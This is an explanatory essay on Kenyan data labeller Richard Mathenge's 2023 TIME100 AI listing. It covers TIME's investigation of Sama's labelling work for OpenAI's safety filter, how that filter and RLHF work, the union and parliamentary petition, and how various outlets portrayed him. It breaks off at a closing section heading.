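# Richard Mathenge on TIME's 2023 AI list, and how the press portrayed the Kenyans who labelled data for ChatGPT

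## What TIME's January 2023 investigation found about Sama and OpenAI

Richard Mathenge is a Kenyan labour organiser who, in 2021 and 2022, led a team in Nairobi that labelled sexually explicit text for OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. In September 2023 TIME named him in its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI, which also included OpenAI's Sam Altman (Musau, *Kenya's Richard Mathenge makes Time Magazine's list of 100 most influential people*, 2023). TIME had made the labelling project public in an investigation published on 18 January 2023, which supplies most of the dates, sums and documents for checking later accounts of his work.

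In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023), a correspondent in TIME's London bureau, described how OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi. Sama's employees there did data labelling, which meant reading each passage and assigning it to a category so that an AI system could learn the categories. Press reports, including Musau's, often call these workers content moderators. Content moderation, which Sama's Nairobi office also did, is a different job in which workers review what users have posted on a platform and decide whether it may stay up.

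### How labelled text becomes a safety filter

GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, was trained on hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet, and it was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. Perrigo estimated that a team of hundreds would have needed decades to clean the text by hand, so OpenAI built a safety filter, a separate model that recognises harmful text. Facebook and other social media companies had already built similar detectors.

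OpenAI published its method in August 2022, a few months before it released ChatGPT. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the system as it stood then. The details are now dated, but later safeguard models such as *ProGuard* (2025) still use the basic idea of sorting content by a written list of categories. Markov and colleagues thank "data workers" and mention "data vendors" without naming any. It is therefore an inference that the paper describes the system Sama contributed to, but the dates, purpose and categories all fit.

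The process starts with finding passages worth labelling, which is hard because they are rare. In a sample of prompts from OpenAI's users, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. The researchers drew on public datasets, web pages and customers' traffic with personal details masked, and they had GPT-3 write examples for categories that had too few. According to the Wall Street Journal's podcast episode *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), the passages that reached Nairobi were also a mix of human writing and AI-generated text.

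Once an early version of the filter existed, the researchers could use it to help choose the next batch. It scored new passages, and they picked some at random, some that it rated as probably harmful, and some with a score close to 0.5, where it was least certain. In a test of this technique, called active learning, about 40% of the passages selected over three rounds earned at least one harmful label, compared with 3.4% of passages picked at random. People reading batches chosen this way would therefore see a much higher proportion of harmful text. Perrigo does not report whether OpenAI used active learning to choose the Nairobi passages.

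Next, a labeller reads each passage and assigns it to a category. OpenAI's scheme had five main categories (sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment), with grades of severity under the first three. Sexual content had four grades: content involving minors, content showing acts that could be illegal in real life, other erotic content, and acceptable material such as sex education. Mathenge's team had nearly the same options, according to TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*: child sexual abuse material, illegal, erotic, nonsexual and a few more. Markov and colleagues add in a footnote that "illegal" corresponded most closely to American law, so if the Nairobi teams used this scheme, Kenyan workers were judging what counted as illegal by a largely American standard.

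Labels of this kind depend partly on judgement, and OpenAI checked them in several ways. Its researchers met regularly with labellers to discuss ambiguous cases. For each category, auditors re-examined ten passages that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the model rated above 50%, to catch both false alarms and misses. In a document Perrigo found, a Sama employee asked OpenAI's researchers in March 2022 whether a story in which consent was ambiguous should count as sexual violence, but the document contains no reply.

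OpenAI then used the labelled passages to train the classifier. It took a GPT model already trained on a large body of text and replaced its last layer with eight small networks, one for each main category and one for each of the three most severe subcategories. With this change, the model can no longer write text. Each network instead gives a passage a score between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the model until the scores match the human labels as closely as possible.

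Markov and colleagues found that human-labelled passages from OpenAI's own traffic made their model better at detecting self-harm content. They used a statistic that reaches 1 when a filter catches every harmful passage and raises no false alarms. A model trained on public and synthetic examples scored 0.086. Adding 60,000 labelled passages from the traffic raised the score to 0.621.

The filter can screen what a chatbot writes before the user sees it, which Karen Hao, the reporter in The Wall Street Journal's episode, compared to a final check on the output. It can also screen training data, so that engineers can remove harmful documents before a later model learns from them. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Perrigo that Sama's employees in Kenya had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which was eventually built into ChatGPT. The spokesperson said their work had also helped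 efforts to remove toxic data from the training datasets of tools like ChatGPT. This statement is the best evidence of how the labels were used, because the workers, who were not told at first that OpenAI was the client, were poorly placed to know. The size of their contribution remains uncertain, as Perrigo could not establish whether other labelling companies had worked on the same project.

### The difference from RLHF

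Some coverage of Mathenge describes his work as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a different process in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns from their judgements. TheWrap explains the Nairobi project as RLHF, and Big Technology Podcast's *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Was Traumatizing* presents its interview with Mathenge as a look at the human side of RLHF.

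OpenAI did use RLHF, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out how. Labellers first wrote model answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. They then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to the same prompt, from best to worst. A ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons. From these pairs a second model, the reward model, learned to give each answer a number r. Its training reduces the quantity

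−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where x is the prompt, a is the answer that the labeller preferred, b is the other answer, and σ turns any number into a probability. The quantity is small when the preferred answer gets a clearly higher number than its rival. In the last step, OpenAI adjusted the language model itself so that its answers earned higher rewards.

RLHF therefore changes the chatbot itself, while a safety filter only checks the text that goes in or comes out. As far as the record shows, different people did the work too. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The two jobs are easy to confuse because those contractors also noted whether an answer contained sexual or violent content, much as Sama's teams did. But Perrigo does not report that Sama's workers ranked answers, and OpenAI's statement to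 him linked their labels to detection and data cleaning. TIME's *Mophat Okinyi* (2024), a profile of a quality analyst on Mathenge's team, also reports that the labels fed a detection algorithm.

### Perrigo's evidence and findings

Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents from Sama and OpenAI, including workers' payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees who had worked on the project. All four asked for anonymity because they feared for their livelihoods. Mathenge's name does not appear in the article. He went public in May 2023 as one of the workers who voted to form a union, and his later prominence is not evidence that he was one of the four.

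The documents show that OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama divided around three dozen workers into three teams, one for each subject, and the first passages arrived in November 2021. Perrigo found that the labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance, while OpenAI paid Sama a contract rate of $12.50 an hour.

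Sama disputes the article's account of pay, workload and counselling, but not the contract rate, which its spokesperson said also had to cover costs such as infrastructure, benefits and team leaders. Reporters for a broadcast that survives as Rev's *Training AI Takes a Heavy Toll on Kenyans* obtained documents showing the same rate. The Star's *Kenyans paid $2 per hour to make ChatGPT less toxic* (2023), which brought the story to Kenyan readers the day after TIME's article, described OpenAI as paying the workers, but Sama employed them and set their wages.

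Contracts, payslips and billing records support the sums and dates in TIME's article. Its descriptions of daily work have weaker support, as they rest mainly on interviews with four of roughly 36 workers. All four said the reading had scarred them mentally. Their testimony is serious, but it cannot show how common such harm was across the three teams.

The amount reported for the work is also hard to reconcile with the staffing and schedule. Both companies said that OpenAI never paid the full $200,000, and OpenAI put the value of the work at about $150,000. At $12.50 an hour, that covers 12,000 hours, which 36 people working 45 hours a week would use up in less than eight weeks. But Sama delivered labels from November until March. Perhaps the teams reached full size late, or Sama billed for only some of the hours. Perrigo gives no breakdown.

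TIME's owner, Marc Benioff, is chief executive of Salesforce, which is an investor in Sama, as TIME disclosed in its profile of Okinyi. Any influence from this connection would probably soften TIME's coverage of Sama, so the connection gives little reason to doubt findings this unfavourable.

Sama cancelled its work for OpenAI in February 2022 and delivered the last labels in March, ending the project eight months early. The company and its employees gave different reasons for the cancellation. Most of the labellers moved to other work at Sama, without the monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One employee recalled that when managers presented the decision as protecting staff, the workers replied that the job was how they provided for their families.

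### The Facebook investigation that came first

Perrigo came to the OpenAI story through an earlier one about Sama. *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (Perrigo, 2022) described a Sama office in Nairobi where nearly 200 people from across Africa moderated content for Facebook. They watched videos, including some of killings and sexual violence, and removed what Facebook had banned. Some took home as little as $1.50 an hour. The article drew on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees and on hundreds of pages of emails, payslips and contracts. It had a broader base of testimony than the OpenAI story would have.

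The story centred on Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator who in 2019 had organised more than 100 colleagues to demand better pay and conditions and to threaten a strike. Sama fired him within weeks, while he was preparing papers to register a union. In its termination letter, the company accused him of bullying and coercion, which he denied. Sama told TIME that no strike or labour action had ever taken place. Motaung spoke under his own name. The Signals Network, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, gave legal and psychological help to sources for the story, according to its *TIME's revelations on Facebook content moderation made possible by whistleblower support* (2022).

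The article, published on 14 February 2022, led Sama to raise moderators' pay by 30% to 50% within weeks, according to Perrigo (2022) in *Facebook Content Moderators in Kenya To Receive Pay Rise*. Sama also published a rebuttal, "What TIME got wrong", which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reposted as *Facebook's contractor's response to allegations of low pay & poor working conditions* (2022). In May, Motaung sued Sama and Facebook's parent company, Meta, in Nairobi, as TIME reported in *Meta Accused of Human Trafficking and Union Busting in Kenya*.

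Perrigo told the Columbia Journalism Review in *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023) that he learned OpenAI had also been a client of Sama only after the Facebook story appeared. He had experimented with GPT-3 for some time and expected interest in such models to grow. OpenAI released ChatGPT while he was still reporting, so his story about an obscure supplier now involved the best-known chatbot in the world.

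He also said in the interview that he was used to moderators who watched videos, so it took him a while to see how reading could be traumatic. One source told him, in his paraphrase, that after weeks and months the material "seeps into your brain". He saw many examples of the texts and called them "pretty grim".

On 17 February 2022, three days after the Facebook article, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues in an internal message that the company would wind down its OpenAI work. When Perrigo's article on that work appeared, the labelling teams had been gone for ten months, and Sama had announced eight days earlier that it would stop doing content moderation altogether.

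## Why TIME named Mathenge in September 2023

TIME published its TIME100 AI list on 7 September 2023, less than eight months after Perrigo's article on Sama and OpenAI. Musau reported for the Kenyan outlet Citizen Digital that TIME, in its profile of Mathenge, praised him for championing the human labour that makes large language models safer to use.

Mathenge told TIME that "we were dealing with serious trauma" and that the human workers behind AI "are being treated as trash". He also said that "it was our obligation to reach out to Parliament", referring to a petition he and three former colleagues had filed in July.

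Other outlets placed more emphasis on the African Content Moderators Union, which Mathenge had helped to organise that spring. According to Context's *Mental trauma*, a Thomson Reuters Foundation report from October 2023, TIME recognised him for his role in organising the union. People of Color in Tech's *TIME100 AI Spotlights Diverse Leaders In AI Influencers List* (2023) lists him as an organiser at the union. Its titles for most other people match those in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023), so TIME probably listed him as an organiser too.

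### How TIME chose the list

TIME's editor in chief, Sam Jacobs (2023), wrote in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* that editors and reporters spent months gathering recommendations from dozens of sources, putting together hundreds of nominations and cutting them down to 100 people, nearly all of whom they interviewed. Naina Bajekal, the executive editor who led the work, said they wanted to highlight industry leaders, people outside the companies who were grappling with ethical questions, and innovators using AI to address social problems.

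Jacobs does not say who the sources were or how the editors measured influence. The listing is an editorial judgement, and readers cannot check why Mathenge made the final 100 when other organisers of the same union did not.

The essay explains why a list dominated by executives and researchers included a data labeller. Jacobs wrote that behind every advance in AI are people, including "the often obscured human labor that makes large language models safer to use", though he does not name Mathenge. Musau's version of the praise for Mathenge has almost the same wording, so he may have taken it from this essay rather than the profile. The union work is therefore the better-supported reason for the listing, since two other outlets cite it.

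Several other people on the list had different roles in the labelling business. Altman ran OpenAI, which had bought the labels from Sama. Alexandr Wang had founded Scale AI, one of the two companies through which OpenAI found its RLHF contractors. Manu Chopra ran Karya, an Indian startup that was trying to help the rural poor benefit from the AI boom. Perrigo had written a TIME cover story about Karya in July.

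### The union vote and the petition

On 1 May 2023, Labour Day in Kenya, current and former employees of outsourcing companies met at the Mövenpick Hotel in Nairobi and voted to form the union. TIME put the attendance at more than 150, while Nation's *Facebook, Youtube and TikTok content moderators in Kenya form labour union* reported 200. Between them they had worked on Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and ChatGPT, and the moderators covered 14 African languages.

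The union took its name from content moderation, and Mathenge used the occasion to argue for the data labellers. He told TIME that they had been "treated as different and less than moderators", although their work was just as important and also dangerous. The magazine quoted him by name four months before it listed him.

Mathenge was one of several leaders. Motaung, the moderator whom Sama had fired in 2019, travelled from South Africa to address the meeting, and Context calls him the union's founder. Nonprofit Quarterly credits a committee of six former employees with organising the vote. Its secretary was James Oyange, who had moderated TikTok videos for Majorel, another outsourcing company. Foxglove, a British legal non-profit that supports the moderators' lawsuits against Meta, and Superrr Lab, a German non-profit, paid for the event. These accounts contain little about Mathenge's part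 in the organising.

In the 2024 documentary *Data Workers Organizing*, Mathenge explains that conditions at Sama led him and his colleagues to form the union, and that he hoped the film would encourage workers elsewhere to do the same. The film features Okinyi and two other former Sama workers. Mathenge argues that "without us, there is no AI", yet the profits end up in the Global North. His demands include living wages, transparent pay, training that leads to better jobs, and labour standards for the whole industry.

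In July 2023, Mathenge and three other former ChatGPT labellers petitioned Kenya's National Assembly to investigate Sama and OpenAI. According to Truthout, the petition described temporary contracts that did not adequately explain the work. Mercy Sumbi, a litigator who announced the filing, said parliament should find out how the companies "got away with such exploitation".

The petitioners also asked for new legislation on how companies outsource "harmful and dangerous technology work" in Kenya, and for existing laws to cover exposure to harmful material, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. These changes were mainly meant for future workers, because Sama had delivered its last labels to OpenAI 16 months earlier.

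In The Standard's *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*, Mathenge called it "a good thing" to bring in investors who could reduce youth unemployment, as long as the working environment was right. If the companies provided both jobs and good conditions, he said, "we will have no reason to fight". Sama told the newspaper that it had not completed its pilot project with OpenAI and had left content moderation in March 2023. OpenAI declined to comment.

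### How far the investigation explains the listing

Some links between Perrigo's investigation and the listing are documented. TIME published both, on the same subject, and Mathenge belonged to the workforce the investigation described. Perrigo also wrote or co-wrote at least seven entries on the list, including Altman's. When TIME covered the union vote in May, it noted that it had been the first to reveal the labellers' conditions. People of Color in Tech begins its summary of Mathenge's listing with the January investigation, then covers the vote and the petition, though it is unclear whether TIME's profile follows the same order.

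It is reasonable to infer that the investigation led to the listing, since TIME's editors would have known about the Nairobi labellers from their own correspondent. But Jacobs does not say who nominated Mathenge, and any of the dozens of sources could have recommended him. They could have noticed him for other reasons, since by September he had spoken publicly at the founding of a union, petitioned parliament and given interviews to other outlets.

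The union's origins also go back to an earlier TIME story, about Motaung. Foxglove said in a press release that the magazine's reporting on him "kicked off a wave of legal action and organizing" that helped lead to the May meeting. Foxglove was not neutral, since it was supporting the resulting lawsuits and had helped pay for the meeting, but the dates fit its account. The Motaung story appeared 11 months before the OpenAI one.

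TIME benefits from showing that its journalism had consequences, and honouring someone from a story it broke helps it do that. This is a reason to check its judgement of Mathenge's influence against what happened to the union and the petition.

### What became of the union and the petition

The union's organisers told Context in October 2023 that it had about 400 members, up from the 150 or so who had voted in May. Eleven months later, TIME gave the figure as "more than 400". Most of the growth therefore came in the first five months, and the list appeared only in the last of them, so there is little sign that the listing brought in many members. The figures are hard to verify. Mathenge told Context that some workers joined secretly because they feared for their jobs, and that many were breadwinners who would struggle to find other work.

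Legal status proved harder to obtain. Kenya Law's *Labour Relations Act* distinguishes a registered trade union from other bodies, and the Registrar of Trade Unions handles registration. The May 2023 vote was a decision to seek registration. In October, Coda Story's *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (2023) reported that the union had not yet registered.

Oyange told Nonprofit Quarterly that by the following spring the organisers had submitted a promoters' certificate and drafted a constitution, but the ministry had not replied. He believed the government saw the outsourcing companies as investors who created jobs for young people, and that it feared a union would drive them away. The magazine gives only his side. In September 2024 the union was still waiting, according to TIME.

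Whether it has registered since then is unclear. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* describes it and a newer group, the Data Labelers Association, as organisations that moderators are only "beginning to establish".

The outcome of the petition is unclear too. Neither Nonprofit Quarterly's account of the union's first year nor TIME's 2024 profile of Okinyi mentions a parliamentary inquiry or a new law. It is also unclear whether Kenya had any law specifically on data labelling by 2026.

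Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a court ruled that outsourced workers in general may join trade unions and benefit from collective agreements at the places where they work. The ruling matters to data labellers because the company that uses their labels often doesn't employ them. But its practical value to them depends on having a collective agreement, and a union still waiting to register is poorly placed to negotiate one.

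Many of the complaints from 2023 persisted in 2026. In March, 404 Media reported that the Data Labelers Association was organising for better pay, mental health services and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. The Standard reported that more than 100 former workers were seeking accountability for conditions they called exploitative (Nabiswa, in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*). In November, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) described a continuing dispute over who is accountable when moderators in Nairobi say the work has damaged their health.

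Mathenge gained a place in policy discussions. Sundance Collab's short biography, *Richard Mathenge*, describes his work with Partnership on AI, an organisation that develops AI policies, and includes the TIME listing among his honours. It does not indicate whether the listing helped him gain that place, or whether any policy changed because of him.

### Recognition and power over employers

Mathenge is well known, but a place on a magazine's list arguably gives him no power over employers. His own case supports this view. Sama had given up its OpenAI work in 2022, so when TIME listed him, he had no employer left to negotiate with about that job. Sama told Context that it had "applauded" the formation of the union, but the company had little to lose by doing so, as it had already left content moderation.

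Employers can also move the work to another country. TIME's *Kauna Malgwi* (2024), a profile of a Nigerian moderator who also helped lead the union, reports that Meta and other companies were looking for moderation contractors outside Kenya after the lawsuits there. If a company can change countries faster than a union can register, public attention in Nairobi may lead the company to move the jobs elsewhere.

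Publicity has been a disadvantage for some organisers. Oyange said that a recruiter approved him for a job in 2023 and then stopped replying. He said a contact inside the company later told him that his name was "all over the internet" as an advocate for workers' rights and that hiring him would complicate things. This is Oyange's account of a private conversation, but it fits Mathenge's report that other workers were hiding their membership.

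Even a court victory may not change the industry much. A Kenyan labour court ruled in June 2023 that Meta was the primary employer of the Facebook moderators in Nairobi. More than a year later, Meta was still appealing and had not made the redundancy payments the moderators believed it owed. Paul Barrett, who studies the industry at New York University, told Coda Story that litigation does not restructure an industry. He thinks meaningful change requires technology companies to bring most or all of their moderation in-house.

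TIME listed Mathenge as influential, which does not require control over an employer. The list also includes writers, artists and an 18-year-old campaigner, Sneha Revanur, none of whom run AI companies. Not everyone on the list saw inclusion as a mark of approval. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, said she was honoured to appear with friends but hoped the influence of "some of the worst people", who were also on the list, would wane.

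Publicity can also put pressure on employers where the law does not. Joan Kinyua, a campaigner for data workers, pointed to "name and shame" campaigns in an interview with the AI Now Institute. Sama, for example, raised its Facebook moderators' pay within weeks of TIME's 2022 article. Sarah T. Roberts, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who has interviewed moderators in several countries, told Coda Story that technology companies want to automate the job because AI tools "don't go on strike" and "don't talk to reporters". In her view, collective bargaining is the only way to change conditions, and workers who speak publicly can help build support for it.

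This reply answers the objection as far as it concerns the meaning of influence. It is weaker as evidence that the listing helped workers, because the pay rise followed an investigation based on payslips and internal documents, which puts much more pressure on a company than an entry on a list of influential people. There is no comparable evidence that pay or conditions changed after September 2023. Oyange thought the union's announcement may have brought a slight improvement in one market for a while. By spring 2024, he said, conditions had generally worsened, especially after the outsourcing company Teleperformance merged with Majorel.

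### The 2024 listings of Mophat Okinyi and Kauna Malgwi

TIME named Okinyi and Malgwi, also from the union, in its second list in September 2024. Perrigo, who wrote both profiles, says Okinyi's labelling work helped to make ChatGPT a success "at great personal cost". He also cites Okinyi's organising. Okinyi had spoken out about conditions at Sama, helped to start the union and become its chairperson. He had also used his savings to found Techworker Community Africa, which teaches AI workers and students about their rights and helps them avoid precarious short-term contracts.

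Malgwi had moderated Facebook content for Sama and had not worked on the OpenAI project. Perrigo connects her to AI by explaining that moderators' decisions also helped Meta train systems that detect similar content. In 2023 she and around 260 others lost their jobs when Sama ended its Facebook work. She went on to lead the union's Nigerian chapter, which informs young people about their rights before they sign up to work for technology companies.

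In February 2024 Malgwi testified at the European Parliament about how moderation had affected her health and about her pride in reporting terrorist content before attacks could take place. Two months later, the Parliament agreed to pass the Platform Work Directive, a law on the employment status and rights of platform workers. Perrigo writes that Malgwi "helped influence laws outside of Africa", but the timing alone does not establish that her testimony affected the result.

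TIME chose all three people for similar reasons. Each had done hidden work that made a technology company's product safer, and had then organised others who did it. The 2024 profiles describe results such as an office in the union, a new organisation and testimony to a parliament. These are more specific than the results Musau reports for Mathenge, partly because the union was only four months old when TIME listed him.

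Profiles of individuals can also make shared work look like one person's achievement. Perrigo credits Okinyi with founding Techworker Community Africa, while the biography published with Mathenge's documentary calls him a co-founder. By the end of 2024, TIME had honoured three leaders of a union with about 400 members. The union was still trying to register when the second list appeared.

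## How other reporters portrayed Mathenge and his colleagues

TIME listed Mathenge mainly as an organiser. Four months earlier, Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the technology newsletter Big Technology, had portrayed him as a team leader who watched his team withdraw. Kantrowitz's profile, *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him* (Kantrowitz, 2023), appeared on 19 May 2023 and also ran in TheWrap.

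### Kantrowitz's profile of a team leader

Kantrowitz begins by describing a job that looked promising. Mathenge had graduated from Africa Nazarene University in 2018 and worked in customer service before Sama hired him in 2021. He first labelled images for self-driving cars, marking people, vehicles and other objects. When that project ended, Sama moved him to the OpenAI work, where he led his team for nine hours a day, five days a week. The pandemic had made jobs scarce, and he told Kantrowitz that finding one in a developing country was "a blessing in itself".

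Much of what Mathenge describes in the profile happened to other people. He could tell his team members were unwell because they lost interest in coming to work. He thought the counsellor was unqualified, and said the man asked basic questions, such as the workers' names and how they found the work. OpenAI told Kantrowitz it had understood that workers would have one-to-one counselling, limits on exposure to explicit content and the right to refuse any task without penalty. Sama did not respond to Kantrowitz.

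The headline describes Mathenge as traumatised, but the article attributes specific symptoms only to Okinyi, who had insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks. Kantrowitz writes more generally that the work left Mathenge "scarred", but also that Mathenge and his colleagues were "very proud" of having made ChatGPT safer. Kantrowitz's main criticism is of AI leaders, who praise the training technique but rarely mention the harm to the workers who carry it out.

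The profile mentions the union in one sentence. Kantrowitz writes that some of the workers later helped establish it, but he does not say that Mathenge was among them, although TIME had quoted Mathenge at the founding vote less than three weeks earlier. The profile describes what Mathenge saw at Sama and how he felt about it, but includes very little about what he was doing in response.

### The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal

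In August 2023 Niamh Rowe reported for The Guardian on the former labellers who had petitioned Kenya's parliament. The subheading, which Techworker Community Africa's *Recent Highlights & Global Press* reproduces, lists psychological trauma, low pay and abrupt dismissals. It refers to both "reading and viewing" graphic content, so it combines the labellers' complaints with those of moderators who watched videos.

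The headline quotes a worker who said the job had destroyed him completely. Business Insider's *Content moderators who worked on ChatGPT say they were traumatized* (2023) repeated the quotation in its own headline and highlighted a former Sama employee who often read up to 700 passages a day. Privacy International's *Kenyan content moderators sue over working conditions*, a short summary of this report and one by TechCrunch, puts more weight on the petitioners' complaint that Sama gave them little psychological support, which the company denied. Mathenge was one of the petitioners at the centre of the story, but the lines other outlets picked up describe how the work affected people and would apply equally to a worker who had never organised anyone.

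The Wall Street Journal had covered the same group a month earlier, in its podcast episode of 11 July. Karen Hao, then a reporter at the newspaper, travelled to Nairobi and interviewed Alex Kairu, Bill Mulinya and Okinyi. A transcription service spelled their names Alex Cairo, Bill Mullina and Mofat Okini, which makes them hard to find by searching. The Wall Street Journal does not name Mathenge in the episode, and even when the presenter, Annie Minoff, describes the petition, she mentions only the other three.

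Mulinya plays the same role in the episode as Mathenge does in Kantrowitz's profile. Mulinya led a team of a few dozen people, moved with them from labelling street scenes to labelling text, and later helped organise the union. He said he and his colleagues decided to stop fighting alone after meeting workers at other companies with very similar experiences. Kairu, who labelled violent content, and Okinyi, who labelled sexual content, spoke mostly about their lives at home. Okinyi was proud of helping make ChatGPT safe, but asked whether his work had been "worth what I received in return".

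Minoff and Hao connect these stories to ChatGPT's success. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers within days of launch, and Hao argues that ChatGPT became popular partly because people trusted it not to produce awful things. She adds that OpenAI had done most of its safety work in English, so a Kenyan using ChatGPT in Swahili was more likely to see the kind of material that Kenyan workers had helped filter out. She expected demand for such labelling to grow, because users keep finding new ways to misuse chatbots and the filter has to keep up.

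Later that month Hao and Deepa Seetharaman published *Cleaning Up ChatGPT Takes Heavy Toll on Human Workers* in the newspaper. Asia Business Daily's *Worst Experience... Trauma from Grotesque Content, Another Harm of AI Popularity* summarised it for Korean readers without naming any of the workers. The summary describes an industry that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on human feedback, and includes OpenAI's statement that more than 1,000 people did this work for it. The description of a second podcast episode, The Wall Street Journal's *The Human Toll of Making ChatGPT Safe for Users* (2023), refers only to "some quality analysts", a job that Okinyi held and Mathenge did not. It is unconfirmed whether the newspaper article or Hao's later book names Mathenge.

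### How Hao gets from individual harm to empire

Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) is a history of OpenAI that draws on interviews with more than 90 of its current and former executives and employees. In *The True Threat of OpenAI*, a review for The Nation, Deck (2025) identifies Okinyi as the main figure in Hao's account of the Nairobi project. Okinyi had to review 15,000 pieces of content a month and earned less than $13 a day. That is about 700 pieces per working day, the same number that Business Insider took from The Guardian.

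Hao's argument starts with OpenAI's belief in scale. The company's researchers had found that language models improve predictably as their size, training data and computing power increase, so OpenAI gathered as much of the internet as it could rather than selecting better material. A model trained on all that text can reproduce the worst of it. Hao told Scientific American, in *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, that OpenAI wanted a filter because it was trying to expand its commercial business with models that could generate almost anything. The company then found people to label the text in a country with low wages and high unemployment. On this account, what happened to Okinyi resulted from OpenAI's strategy, and a more careful supplier would not have removed the cause.

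Hao then compares Nairobi with other cases. In Colombia she met a refugee who labelled data for pennies per task, and in Chile and Uruguay she met activists opposing data centres that would use scarce drinking water. In each place, she argues, AI companies take labour or natural resources from poorer countries while the wealth goes to a few companies and individuals in the United States. She says the companies justify this by promising to benefit all of humanity, much as European empires claimed a higher purpose. Daily Maverick (2025), a South African outlet, described the empire in her thesis as one built on computing power, data and labour instead of land or oil.

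In Masters of Scale's *How today's AI giants mirror global empires of the past*, Hao argues that AI companies, like empires, take other people's work without credit or payment, exploit labour and monopolise the production of knowledge. She counts both the treatment of people such as Okinyi and the effect of the finished product as exploitation of labour. OpenAI aims to build systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Hao argues that this weakens workers' bargaining position everywhere.

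Hao told Democracy Now!, in *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), that she was criticising a "scale-at-all-costs approach" and not all AI development. She contrasted this approach with that of Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand. The station asked its community whether people wanted a speech recognition tool, got their consent to use recordings of their voices, and trained a working model on a couple of hundred hours of audio.

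Some reviewers accept the reporting but doubt the argument. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'* objects that the chapters on labour seem to "cherrypick" heartrending lives, so readers cannot tell how representative they are. The reviewer also thinks Hao does not develop the comparison with empire in detail, and mentions critics who see "AI colonialism" as ordinary digital capitalism. Deck finds the argument compelling but says Hao often leaves it in the background while she returns to intrigue at OpenAI's offices. He adds that she spends little time on earlier technology companies that expanded in similar ways.

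Hao's account of psychological harm relies on the testimony of a few workers, so the objection that they may not be representative applies more strongly to it than to her points about low pay and outsourcing, which Perrigo had documented.

The comparison with earlier companies is harder for her to answer. Sama's Facebook moderators worked in the same city for similar wages and made similar complaints, and their job did not depend on anyone building a large language model. OpenAI's pursuit of scale can explain why it needed a filter, but the low cost of the labour had more to do with unemployment in Kenya and the outsourcing business that had grown up around it.

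### Mathenge's own account

Mathenge's own account gives him a more active part in events than Kantrowitz's did. In December 2023 he joined two other former moderators and a Kenyan researcher in a conversation with Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, published as *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa* (Hendrix, 2023). Mathenge said people were excited in the first week and felt lucky to have jobs. By the second week of labelling, he said, team members were detached and disturbed, and he contacted them late at night to ask what was wrong.

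Mathenge did not label data himself at first. He said the directors at one point pressed him to do it, but he saw no need. He later decided that if the young people on his team were reading these passages, he should read them too. His testimony therefore covers both the effects on his team and the material itself, but he saw the effects as a supervisor before he knew the material first-hand.

Mathenge said Sama had told workers it was up to them to ask for counselling, but those who asked got no real help. As team leader, he considered himself a "bridge" between the company and the workers. He first raised the problem with managers diplomatically, then went to a director's office and warned that the team would act on its own if nothing changed. He said that the managers thought him arrogant, and that Sama later terminated his contract, when his team was on a different project.

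The conversation includes no response from Sama, and Mathenge gives no dates. According to the biography published with his 2024 film, he worked at the company for two years. He joined in 2021, so he probably left at least several months after the OpenAI work ended in March 2022. He may be right that he lost his job because he complained, but a gap that long would allow for other explanations.

Hendrix also asked Mathenge what he would tell Altman. Mathenge replied that technology executives should take part in the global discussion about regulation and support rules that protect workers as well as profits. He said many of the workers were young people whose parents depended on them. He called the TIME listing "a win for all content moderators, not just for me".

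Mathenge made the film for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which workers document their own industry. In it, he interviews colleagues instead of answering a reporter's questions. He planned it with a team of researchers, and one of them, Adio Dinika, travelled to Nairobi to help with the interviews. He chose video because people struggle to believe that companies that call themselves ethical can treat workers badly, and he wanted viewers to hear from the workers directly.

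Mathenge complained in the film about where the profits go, a year before Hao made a similar point as part of her argument. Both want fair wages, but Hao also wants companies to build smaller models for specific tasks, while Mathenge wants better jobs within the existing industry. A large AI company could meet all of his demands and still fit Hao's definition of an empire.

He has continued to tell the story on film. He took part in *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary by Valerie Veatch, and joined her, Okinyi and two other participants for a panel discussion that Sundance Collab hosts online. His policy work with Partnership on AI is less well documented. It is missing from the biography published with his own film, and Sundance's biography gives no details of what he did there.

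### Victim, witness or organiser

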